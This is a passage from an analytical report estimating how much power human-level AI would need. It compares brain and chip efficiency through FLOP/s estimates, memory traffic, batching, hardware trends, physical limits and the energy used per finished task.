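With $G = 1$, the result is $9.7 \times 10^{14}$ W. This is the smaller of the two results, and it is about 800 times the United States' 2022 generating capacity of $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ W. Correcting step 3 divides both results by about four, which reduces the smaller one to $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ W, still nearly 200 times US capacity. The mistake therefore doesn't explain why the estimate is so large.

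$G$ and $s$ apply to a machine that outthinks humanity. For a machine that does one competent person's work, both equal 1, and the equation reduces to 12 W multiplied by $f$. With the corrected ratio, that is 78 TW, about 65 times US generating capacity.

The paper does not give a FLOP/s figure for the brain, but its data imply one. The simulation ran at about $1.46 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If the computer sustained that rate for eight hours, it performed $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Scaled up to the human brain's $10^{11}$ neurons, that is $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP/s. Each operation used about 185 picojoules. A chip that used half a picojoule per operation would reduce the power by a factor of 370, if the simulation could tolerate such low-precision numbers. Setting $N$ at $10^{15}$ rather than $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ would reduce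 it by a factor of about 400 million.

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

The 78 TW figure is relevant to AI only if a machine with human abilities has to do about as much computing as a detailed simulation of a brain. Stiefel and Coggan assume that it does, writing that equal intelligence requires "the same magnitude of complexity of computations per time". They rule out clever programming as a way to reduce the computing needed, and they don't accept solving mazes or producing text as evidence of human-level intelligence.

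They do defend the presumption. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's biological structure, and they allow that dropping the precise detail might cut the power needed by a factor of a thousand, which would still leave 78 GW. They don't expect a much larger saving, because they think the relation between a neuron's inputs and outputs is very complex. Changes in protein shape, gene activity and chemical pathways inside the cell all affect the signals it sends to other cells, and the simplified neurons of ordinary AI leave these out. They also say clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to count as intelligent.

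Their analogy for the argument is that an ox and a car do the same work when pulling a cart a given distance, because the cart and the road determine the work. The equivalent for thinking would be a minimum amount of computation set by the task. But Stiefel and Coggan's number comes from inside the brain, which is like calculating how much computing it takes to simulate the ox's muscle cells and then requiring the car to do that much computing. Carlsmith similarly points out that forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can.

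The same method also gives absurd results in the other direction. If a person takes ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers, the brain uses 200 J, while the half-picojoule chip would use $5 \times 10^{-13}$ J. By this measure, chips are 400 trillion times as efficient as brains. Both ratios are large because each system is bad at imitating the other's basic operations.

Language models provide a partial test of the presumption. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) writes in *More than MACs* that developers commonly train them with 33 to 70 billion weights. A model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is $7 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, about 60 billion times less than the rate implied by the Blue Brain simulation. Such a model can't do everything a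 competent person does, so this isn't an estimate of $N$ for human-level AI. But writing, summarising and programming are part of people's work, and language models do them with far less computation than the presumption requires.

Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these machines are not truly intelligent. But if "equal intelligence" partly means equal computation, no machine's performance could be evidence against their claim. An employer deciding whether to replace a person would care whether the work was good enough.

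### Carlsmith's estimate of what would be enough

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software. His sample tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He compares his approach to studying an existing brick bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough to build another over the same river. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

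His main method budgets for the signals that pass between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect a task only if it changes what the neuron sends out, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out much of the chemistry. He starts with the synapses:

- The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ of them.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, a range that rests partly on Lennie's energy calculations. This gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ synaptic operations per second.
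- Each synaptic operation takes between 1 and 100 FLOPs to model. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and for other complications.

Multiplying these gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. The model must also compute when each neuron fires. A very simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, updated every tenth of a millisecond, takes about a million, so $10^{11}$ neurons again take $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells, to add little, because most experts treat them as secondary and many are slow or affect whole groups of cells at once.

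He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, and he puts the chance that they need more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s at below 10%. He calls the underlying numbers "back-of-the-envelope calculations". He consulted more than 30 experts but says the way he found them may have favoured lower estimates.

The estimate is especially sensitive to how often synapses are counted. Carlsmith counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some simulators update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, which takes $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. He regards the difference as an engineering problem, since a synapse with no incoming spike contributes nothing to the immediate calculation.

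Having enough FLOP/s is also a long way from having the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Nobody has yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, according to Carlsmith's 2020 report, and computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### The power needed on a current chip

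The half-picojoule figure assumes that the chip runs at its rated speed, but in practice its arithmetic units are idle much of the time, until data arrives. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that attempts to measure AI by its basic operations depend heavily on assumptions about utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity in use. The third column below assumes that the chip reaches a third of its rated speed and still draws 1,000 W.

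| FLOP/s needed | Power at full speed | Power at a third of full speed | Equivalent in 20 W brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 5 W | 15 W | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| $10^{15}$ | 500 W | 1.5 kW | 25 to 75 |
| $10^{17}$ | 50 kW | 150 kW | 2,500 to 7,500 |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the machine uses less power than a brain. At his central estimate, it uses as much as tens of brains, which agrees with the 1 kW in *Brain Efficiency*. At the top, it uses 150 kW, as much as thousands of brains but about 500 million times less than the 78 TW that follows from Stiefel and Coggan's simulation. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Using them would halve every figure in the table on a chip that processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

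These figures cover only the chip and would be higher with the rest of the server and the cooling included. A machine that needs only $10^{13}$ FLOP/s would use half a percent of the chip's capacity, so the 5 W figure applies only if about 200 copies share the chip. Carlsmith also assumes ample memory that the processor can reach quickly, but moving weights out of memory can take more energy than the arithmetic.

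### Synaptic operations per joule

One can also compare brains and chips without estimating how much computation intelligence requires, by asking how much energy each uses for one basic step. Olin-Ammentorp takes a synaptic operation as the brain's basic step. He assumes a 20 W brain with $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, whose neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average. For the lower number of synapses,

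$$\frac{10^{14} \times 0.7\ \text{per second}}{20\ \text{W}} = 3.5\times10^{12}\ \text{synaptic operations per joule}.$$

With $10^{15}$ synapses the result is 35 trillion per joule. Each synaptic operation therefore uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules.

A calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which Sandberg reports, gives one of the lower estimates. Meier estimated that each spike uses $10^{-10}$ J and each transmission at a synapse uses $10^{-14}$ J. If $10^{11}$ neurons each fire once a second and $10^{15}$ synapses each receive one signal a second, spikes and synapses use 10 W each, which adds up to the brain's 20 W. Dividing the full 20 W among the $10^{15}$ synaptic operations each second gives 0.02 picojoules per operation.

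Olin-Ammentorp compares his range with a survey of 170 AI accelerators. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, which is below even the low estimate for the brain. Some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed that figure. He expects that, if current trends continue, a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation within about a decade. He thinks the brain's more important advantages are in memory and learning.

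The comparison probably makes chips look slightly more efficient relative to the brain than they are. Chipmakers usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but people liken the pair to one synaptic operation. Counting each synaptic operation as two raises the brain's range to 7 to 70 trillion operations per joule.

The brain's score also falls when its neurons fire less often. This makes the score a poor measure of efficiency, because a low firing rate is one of the brain's main ways of saving energy. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the range falls to between 0.8 and 8 trillion per joule, and more of the accelerators would beat the low end. A brain that did the same thinking with half as many spikes, on the same 20 W, would get half the score.

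### How much a synaptic operation is worth

Counting a synaptic operation as one multiplication and one addition may underestimate how much computation it does. Its effect on the receiving cell takes time to build and fade, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 FLOPs for this alone. The synapse also changes its own strength as it works, so the same operation can contribute to learning. Whether it releases transmitter is partly random, and Olin-Ammentorp says this randomness may be useful for calculations that sample from many possibilities.

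Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, complicate these estimates further because they combine signals before the signals reach the cell body. Carlsmith describes a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. A typical neuron receives some 4,200 signals a second by Olin-Ammentorp's figures, so each synaptic operation would correspond to nearly 5 million FLOPs. The whole brain would then require $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, or 1 GW on the half-picojoule chip.

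This study is the best evidence for a very high count, but several things weaken it. The researchers thought a smaller network might do the same job. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. They were also predicting the timing of individual spikes and the cell's voltage very precisely, and nobody knows whether the brain needs that much precision.

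The branching structure of dendrites is a reason to expect them to add less. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one further function to the sum. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, that takes 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and applies its own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they can't have more junctions than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. But this limit assumes that the model processes every input at each step. If the model processes inputs only when spikes arrive but recalculates each branch every millisecond, hundreds of branches could multiply the FLOPs a hundredfold or more.

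Chips also waste operations that the brain avoids. A chip running an ordinary neural network multiplies every input by its weight, even when the input is zero, while a count of the brain's synaptic operations leaves out silent synapses. If nine in ten inputs are zero, the chip does ten multiplications for every one that affects the result. Some newer chips can skip the zeros.

In other respects a synaptic operation does less than a multiplication. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a single addition can represent its immediate effect without multiplying. The synapse's strength is also imprecise. One study that Carlsmith cites found that it holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and others suggest that some synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. By comparison, a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and gets the same answer every time.

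A nervous system may also use many synaptic operations to reach a result that a program could compute directly. For example, a neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects appears to perform a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication in its dendrites and cell body. A computer can do those three calculations without modelling the neuron or its synapses. Similarly, about 30 neurons produce the rhythm that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives, and Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate that rhythm without modelling any neurons. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told him that its biological machinery also keeps the transitions between rhythms smooth, which most computer models fail to do.

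## Where AI chips use energy and how far that could fall

The half picojoule per operation used above covers multiplication and addition, and assumes the numbers are already at the chip's arithmetic units. In a language model, they usually have to be fetched from memory first, and fetching a weight can take far more energy than using it.

### One token's path through a chip

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 34 MB of registers beside its arithmetic units and another 50 MB of cache, according to Olin-Ammentorp. Data that doesn't fit there has to stay in 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which is separate from the processor but in the same package. The cache is fast but takes up a lot of space, because each bit needs six transistors, and recent manufacturing processes have barely shrunk it. High-bandwidth memory is denser but slower, and the H100 can read up to 3.3 TB from it each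 second.

A model with 10 billion weights of 8 bits each fills 10 GB, more than a hundred times what the registers and cache can hold. To produce one token, the chip reads the weights of the model's first layer, multiplies them by the incoming numbers and adds up the products. It then overwrites those weights with the next layer's and repeats the process through the last layer, whose output determines the token. The chip has to read all 10 GB again for the next token.

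Reading the weights takes 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations, which the H100 can do in 20 microseconds at its rated speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. So when the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's efficiency as up to $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s per watt, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. If the chip drew its full rated power of 700 W while reading memory at full speed, each bit would take 27 picojoules. This is an upper bound, because the chip draws less than its rated power when most of its arithmetic units are idle. The table also includes an illustrative figure of 5 picojoules per bit for the memory alone, or about 130 W at full speed.

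| Work for one token, 10 billion weights | Energy per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers | 0.7 pJ per operation | 0.014 J |
| Reading weights, memory alone (assumed) | 5 pJ per bit | 0.4 J |
| Reading weights, whole chip's power | 27 pJ per bit | 2.1 J |

On these figures, reading the weights takes about 30 to 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Better manufacturing tends to widen this gap. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, explains that smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help memory less, because the energy and time needed to move data depend on how far it travels. A processor's larger caches use the same technology as its smallest one but are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. He says memory already takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. In his view, a manufacturer could easily build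 a chip capable of $10^{19}$ operations a second but could not supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

### How batching spreads the cost

Batching reduces this cost because the chip can apply each weight to many users' tokens before replacing it. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token, for a batch of $b$ requests, as

$$E(b) = \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b}.$$

Here $k$ is the energy to load the weights once, however many requests share them, and $m$ is the energy that each extra token adds. With $k = 2.1$ J and $m = 0.014$ J from the example, a token takes 2.1 J for one user, 0.22 J in a batch of ten and 0.035 J in a batch of a hundred. At a batch of 150 the two terms are equal, so even an unlimited batch could only halve the energy per token from there.

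In practice $m$ is larger, because for every new token the chip also has to read a stored record of the conversation's earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. Each user has a different record, so a single read can't serve several users.

Suppose each record takes up 1 GB. Reading it adds 0.21 J per token, which raises $m$ to about 0.23 J. With a single user, each token then takes 2.35 J. The H100 has room for 70 such records beside the 10 GB model, and with 70 users each token takes 0.26 J. Batching therefore cuts the energy per token by a factor of nine, compared with up to 150 without the records. It also slows the replies, because the chip has to read all 80 GB at each step. That takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 40 tokens a second, compared with 300 for a single user.

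Measurements show the same trade-off. Olin-Ammentorp plots results from the public ML.Energy benchmark for 12 language models on H100 and B200 chips. As batches grow, energy per token falls and then levels off, while the delay between tokens increases. The investor Tunguz reports that cloud computing is 40% more energy-efficient than running models locally, and he points to batching, which a machine with one user can't do. The gap is much smaller than the ninefold saving in the example, but it also reflects the different chips in local and cloud machines.

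Dettmers says that efficient installations for large models need many users to fill their batches, which is one reason freely available models have had less impact than people expected. He thinks better software could remove the advantage of having many users for models of around 300 billion weights.

### What the brain holds in memory

A brain can take in information from several senses while planning and acting, but it can't batch dozens of unrelated requests and answer them at once. It is efficient without batching because it doesn't have to move stored information to a separate processor.

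It also appears to have far more memory than any chip. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits each:

$$\frac{10^{14} \times 4.7\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} \approx 59\ \text{TB}.$$

With $10^{15}$ synapses, the result is 590 TB. Of the 170 accelerators he surveyed, the one with the most memory has 288 GB, so it would take about 200 such chips to hold the lower estimate and 2,000 to hold the higher one. At 1,000 W each, they would draw between 200 kW and 2 MW.

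Reading all 59 TB of a brain-sized memory once takes about 2,400 to 13,000 J, at 5 to 27 picojoules per bit. A 20 W brain uses that much energy in two to eleven minutes. A machine with a single user would use that much for each token if every token required reading the whole memory.

Human-level AI may not need that much memory, however. Some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths, and if all did, the estimate would fall to between 12.5 and 125 TB. These are also estimates of storage capacity, and nobody knows how much of that capacity a person uses at work. A language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, less than 1/800 of the 59 TB estimate.

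### How fast chips are improving

An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. It uses 700 W, 35 times the brain's power, so matching the brain on that estimate would take a 35-fold gain in efficiency.

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that leading accelerators had become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which means doubling about every two years. At that rate the time for a 35-fold gain is

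$$\frac{\ln 35}{\ln 1.4} \approx 10.6\ \text{years},$$

and a 200-fold gain would take 15.7 years. Counting from the H100's release, the first would arrive around 2033 and the second around 2038.

The energy efficiency of AI chips may be improving by less than 40% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats that figure but also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, or grows 29% a year. It adds that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. The rough B200 rating used earlier in this report, $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, is about 1.4 times that of the H100, released two years earlier. That is a gain of about 20% a year, though two chips are weak evidence of a trend.

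| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a 35-fold gain | Time for a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.6 years | 15.7 years |
| 29% | 13.8 years | 20.6 years |
| 20% | 19.5 years | 29 years |

The target also depends on whether we count the power used by the whole data centre or only by the chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that a significant share of the rest goes to cooling. If a 700 W chip accounts for 40% of the power, the data centre draws 1,750 W for each chip, nearly as much as 90 brains. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a 90-fold gain would take about 13 years. Chips that produced less heat would need less cooling, but the other equipment would also have to become more efficient.

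### How much room physics leaves

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that the energy efficiency of conventional chips could still rise about 200-fold before reaching its limits. They considered the energy that chips use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, as well as leakage current. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this estimate for how much present chip technology can still improve.

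If the H100 became 200 times more energy-efficient, it could perform $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 3.5 W, less than a fifth of the brain's power. If human-level AI needs $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the same gain would cut the power needed from 70 kW to 350 W, still more than 17 times the brain's. So whether conventional chips could match the brain's efficiency depends partly on how much computation the brain's tasks require, which is much less certain than the engineering limit.

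Forethought takes today's efficiency to be $10^{13}$ FLOP/J, about seven times the H100's figure for 16-bit numbers. The B200 would come close to $10^{13}$ with 4-bit numbers if each halving of number length doubled its speed. An estimate that starts from $10^{13}$ and then applies the gain from shorter numbers would therefore count that gain twice.

The Landauer limit on erasing a bit leaves far more room. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Forethought reasons that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, and it rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives

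$$\frac{3\times10^{20}\ \text{erasures per joule}}{10\ \text{erasures per FLOP}} = 3\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/J},$$

or 3 million times today's efficiency. At that limit, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would take about 33 microwatts. Even if the 40% trend continued, chips would need 44 years to get there.

Ten erasures per operation is very few. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers first forms 64 one-bit products and then adds them, discarding intermediate results. If it erased 1,000 bits per operation, the room for improvement would shrink from 3 million-fold to 30,000-fold. Reliable switching takes perhaps five to fifty times the Landauer energy, which would shrink it further, to between 600-fold and 6,000-fold. Forethought's calculation, which it presents as a rough estimate, also leaves out the energy needed to move data. It is best read as showing that Landauer's limit is not what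 constrains chips today.

Reversible computing could in principle go below the Landauer limit by avoiding erasure. A computer that adds 3 and 5, keeps the 8 and discards both inputs has lost information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If it keeps the 3 as well, it can recover the 5 by subtraction. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its working memory. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that the copy needs blank memory, which itself takes energy to provide. The computer also has to work slowly. The extra storage and slow operation make reversible computing a poor fit for chips that already have trouble supplying data fast enough.

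### Shorter numbers

Shorter numbers save energy because they need smaller arithmetic circuits and there are fewer bits to move. Storing the 10 billion weights in 16 bits would raise the energy of reading them in the example from 2.1 to 4.2 J, while 4 bits would reduce it to 1.1 J. According to Epoch AI, halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do.

Shortening number formats can save little more energy. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI says they can shrink little or no further. Going from 4 bits to 1 could reduce the data by at most another factor of four, if the model still worked. A 4-bit weight is already about as coarse as a synapse that stores 4.7 bits. Dettmers, whose research established which short formats work best, says further changes involve trade-offs, such as saving memory but computing less efficiently.

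### Using fewer weights at a time

Many language models divide part of their network into sections called experts and use only a few of them for each token. If a model uses one expert in twenty, that part needs a twentieth of the arithmetic. For a single user, reading that part's weights also takes a twentieth of the energy.

Batching reduces the second saving, because different tokens use different experts. If 100 tokens are each assigned at random to one of twenty experts, the chance that a particular expert goes unused is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so the chip reads almost all the weights. Ignoring the key-value cache, if the 10 GB model in the example consisted entirely of such experts, a single user's token would take 95% less energy, but a token in a batch of 100 would take only about 38% less. A much larger batch would spread the energy of reading the weights over more tokens, but each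 user's cache takes up memory, which limits the batch size.

The brain avoids this conflict because its synapses hold its memory. Sparse activity would save more energy in chips if engineers could also put memory where the computation happens.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

One way to do this is to put much more fast memory on the processor, so that the weights can stay in place while the data for each token passes from one small core to the next. But this memory uses six transistors per cell and takes up a lot of space. Holding the 10 GB model would take 200 caches like the H100's. Olin-Ammentorp notes that even the Cerebras CS-3, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, may need external memory for large models. Other designs link many chips together.

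A more radical approach uses the memory to do the arithmetic. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a device in a grid. Voltages along the rows represent the inputs, and the current through each device equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents from all the devices in a column add up in a single wire, so the column performs many multiplications and additions without fetching a weight. Electrical noise makes the result less exact, and converting it back into digital form takes energy. Olin-Ammentorp thinks avoiding such conversions is one of the best opportunities for brain-inspired hardware.

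Engineers can also build a model's weights into the chip's wiring. For example, a circuit that always multiplies by 5 can shift a binary number two places, which multiplies it by 4, and then add the original number, so it needs no stored weight and no general-purpose multiplier. But a new model would require a new chip. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A programmable chip can work on many successive models in that time.

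If any of these designs eliminated the energy needed to load the weights, $k$ in the batching formula would fall from 2.1 J to zero. For one user with a 1 GB record, the energy per token would then fall from 2.35 to 0.23 J, a tenfold reduction. With 70 users, it would fall from 0.26 to 0.23 J, or about 12%. Putting the memory beside the arithmetic would therefore help most in a robot or a phone that serves one person. It would save much less in a busy data centre, unless the chip also held the users' records close to the arithmetic units or did the arithmetic with less energy.

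### Neuromorphic chips

The neuromorphic devices Riaz describes include event-driven cameras, which are based on the retina. Each pixel responds only when it detects a change, whereas an ordinary camera records every pixel dozens of times a second, even if most of the scene stays still. The Australian company BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that have to run on very little power.

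These are good applications because most of the input stays the same from one moment to the next. A language model gets a new token at every step, and a conventional model processes each token with most or all of its weights. It would benefit in the same way only if most of its internal signals were zero or unchanged. If 2% of the signals were active, the chip could skip up to 98% of the multiplications. But on an H100 with one user, skipping them would save less than 1% of the energy if the chip still read all the weights.

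Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs and take over particular jobs, while GPUs remain very good at the dense, repetitive arithmetic of today's AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) are more ambitious. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, they argue that scaling present methods is unlikely to fix AI's high energy use, and they include sparse, event-driven computation in a research programme for the coming decade. Their proposal involves new models as well as new chips, because nearly all current investment goes into networks designed for GPUs. That makes the gains harder to predict than those from a better GPU, which can run existing models straight away.

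### Smaller models with the same abilities

Developers can also save energy on the same chip by using a smaller model. A model with a tenth as many weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic and memory traffic for its weights. If it does the same work with the same number of tokens, it uses far less energy.

Tunguz reports a 5.3-fold rise between 2023 and 2025 in "intelligence per watt", a measure of how well models answer queries relative to the power they use. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The gain from chips was about 30% a year, close to the slower of Epoch AI's two rates. If models and chips kept improving at the same pace, a 35-fold gain would take a little over four years. But the result concerns queries that small local models can already answer, and Tunguz says cloud models remain essential for long reasoning and the hardest technical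 subjects, which human-level AI would also have to handle.

Dettmers's work on programming agents shows that a model's performance can depend heavily on the software around it. In a January 2026 post, he describes testing a model with 8 billion weights on SWE-bench, where an AI has to fix reported bugs in real code. At first it solved almost nothing, partly because it misspelled the names of functions it was trying to look up. Matching each name to the closest real one raised its score to 7%, and closing tags that the model had left open raised it to 14%. Further fixes of this kind brought it to 24%, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These changes add very little computation per token. Much of the small model's apparent weakness came from clerical errors, although one benchmark can't establish that the two models have equal abilities.

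Companies have claimed much larger gains. Ars Technica's *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* (2025) reports Google's own figure, a 33-fold drop in one year. If Google's chips improved by 40% in that time, other changes must account for the remaining factor of about 24. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also describes a massive fall in energy per query, though uses that need much more energy are becoming popular.

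### Whether hardware gains are running out

Dettmers, of the Allen Institute for AI, argues that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. He says their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later progress came from one-off changes, including 16-bit arithmetic, specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects small further gains from better memory and packaging, and thinks improvements in how racks of chips work together may continue until 2026 or 2027 before they run out too. He concludes that AI is close to its physical limits and that artificial general intelligence, which he defines to include physical work, will not happen.

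The claim about cost does not fit the data. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It measures performance in bit-operations, which appear to weight each operation by the length of its numbers. If so, the switch to shorter numbers can't explain the rise. The threefold gain in computation per watt between the A100 and the B200 also came after 2018.

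Dettmers's point about one-off features is stronger. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations a GPU performs each second grew by only about 20% a year, and that specialised circuits and shorter number formats added to that. Since 2015, machine-learning performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year. Much of the progress therefore came from changes like those Dettmers lists, and the 40% trend in energy efficiency may slow as they run out. But slower progress wouldn't make human-level AI impossible. Even if chips never improved again, the chip would use between 500 W and 1.5 kW on Carlsmith's central estimate.

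Dan Fu, a vice president at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within a week. His company sells computing for AI, and his team writes the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument that developers use current hardware very inefficiently. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of the operations the chips are rated for, and inference often achieves less than 10%. He adds that developers trained existing models on older chips, before the newest large clusters were available.

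Better software can't necessarily recover a chip's unused arithmetic capacity. In the example with 70 users, the H100 spends 24 milliseconds reading memory and needs only 1.4 milliseconds for arithmetic, so its utilisation is 6% even though the memory is working at full speed. Fu's single-digit figure fits Dettmers's claim that memory traffic is the main constraint. Programmers can still reduce that traffic, for instance by shrinking the key-value cache. Training does more calculations with each weight it reads, so raising utilisation from 20% to 60% may be more realistic there. That would triple the work done per hour, but energy efficiency would improve by less, because busy arithmetic units draw more power than idle ones.

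The two men later debated their essays on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and, according to its published outline, converged on the view that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

Newer data suggest that chip designers are making progress on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the newer stock of chips can run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic. The index does not measure energy, so the saving in joules could be smaller.

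## Energy used per finished task

The comparisons so far depend on how much computation the brain's work requires, which nobody knows. When a person and a machine can both finish the same task, we can instead measure how many joules each uses to finish it, without having to decide whether a synaptic operation is worth one FLOP or five million.

The method covers only work that machines can already do, and it ignores the energy that people and machines used to learn it. Someone must also judge whether the two results are equally good, which is harder than measuring electricity use.

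### Joules per word

People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20 W brain uses

$$\frac{20\ \text{J/s} \times 60\ \text{s/min}}{200\ \text{words/min}} = 6\ \text{J per word}.$$

Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy a person uses per spoken word with public measurements of 12 language models, counting two tokens per word. He finds that the models use distinctly less energy per word than people, even allowing for speaking rates from 100 to 300 words a minute (12 to 4 J per word). He counts the brain's full 20 W, including the power it uses to regulate the body and process sights and sounds, because a person cannot switch those functions off.

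The models' advantage over the brain depends on batching, which means serving many users at once. In the earlier example of a model with 10 billion weights on an H100, each token took 0.26 J with 70 users and 2.35 J with one. At two tokens per word, that is about 0.5 J per word with 70 users and 4.7 J with one, and 4.7 J is only slightly less than the brain uses.

Words are also a poor measure of difficult work. If someone takes an hour to write a careful 500-word memo, their brain uses 20 Wh, or 144 J per word, 24 times the figure for conversation. Some language models likewise produce many hidden tokens of reasoning before they answer. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that his comparison assumes language is necessary for effective thought.

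### Energy per answer and per delegated task

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates, from 13 sources, of the energy AI uses per task. It adjusts them so that each covers the server plus the building's cooling and power equipment, then takes the median of the most comparable estimates for each task. The last column below shows how long a 20 W brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy | Range | Running time of a brain |
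|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 7.5 hours |

The energy figure for a short answer is fairly reliable. Five estimates for ordinary chatbots, including Google's measurement across its own data centres, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 Wh for large, well-run services. A short answer in TokWatt has 250 to 500 tokens, so at two tokens per word it uses about 5 to 10 J per word, close to the brain's 6 J. The advantage over the brain that Olin-Ammentorp found therefore seems to disappear for commercial chatbots once the energy used by the server and the building is included.

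The evidence for reasoning answers is much thinner. Nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 Wh figure come from a single modelling study and were inferred from response times and assumptions about the hardware. The top of the range is 30 times the bottom.

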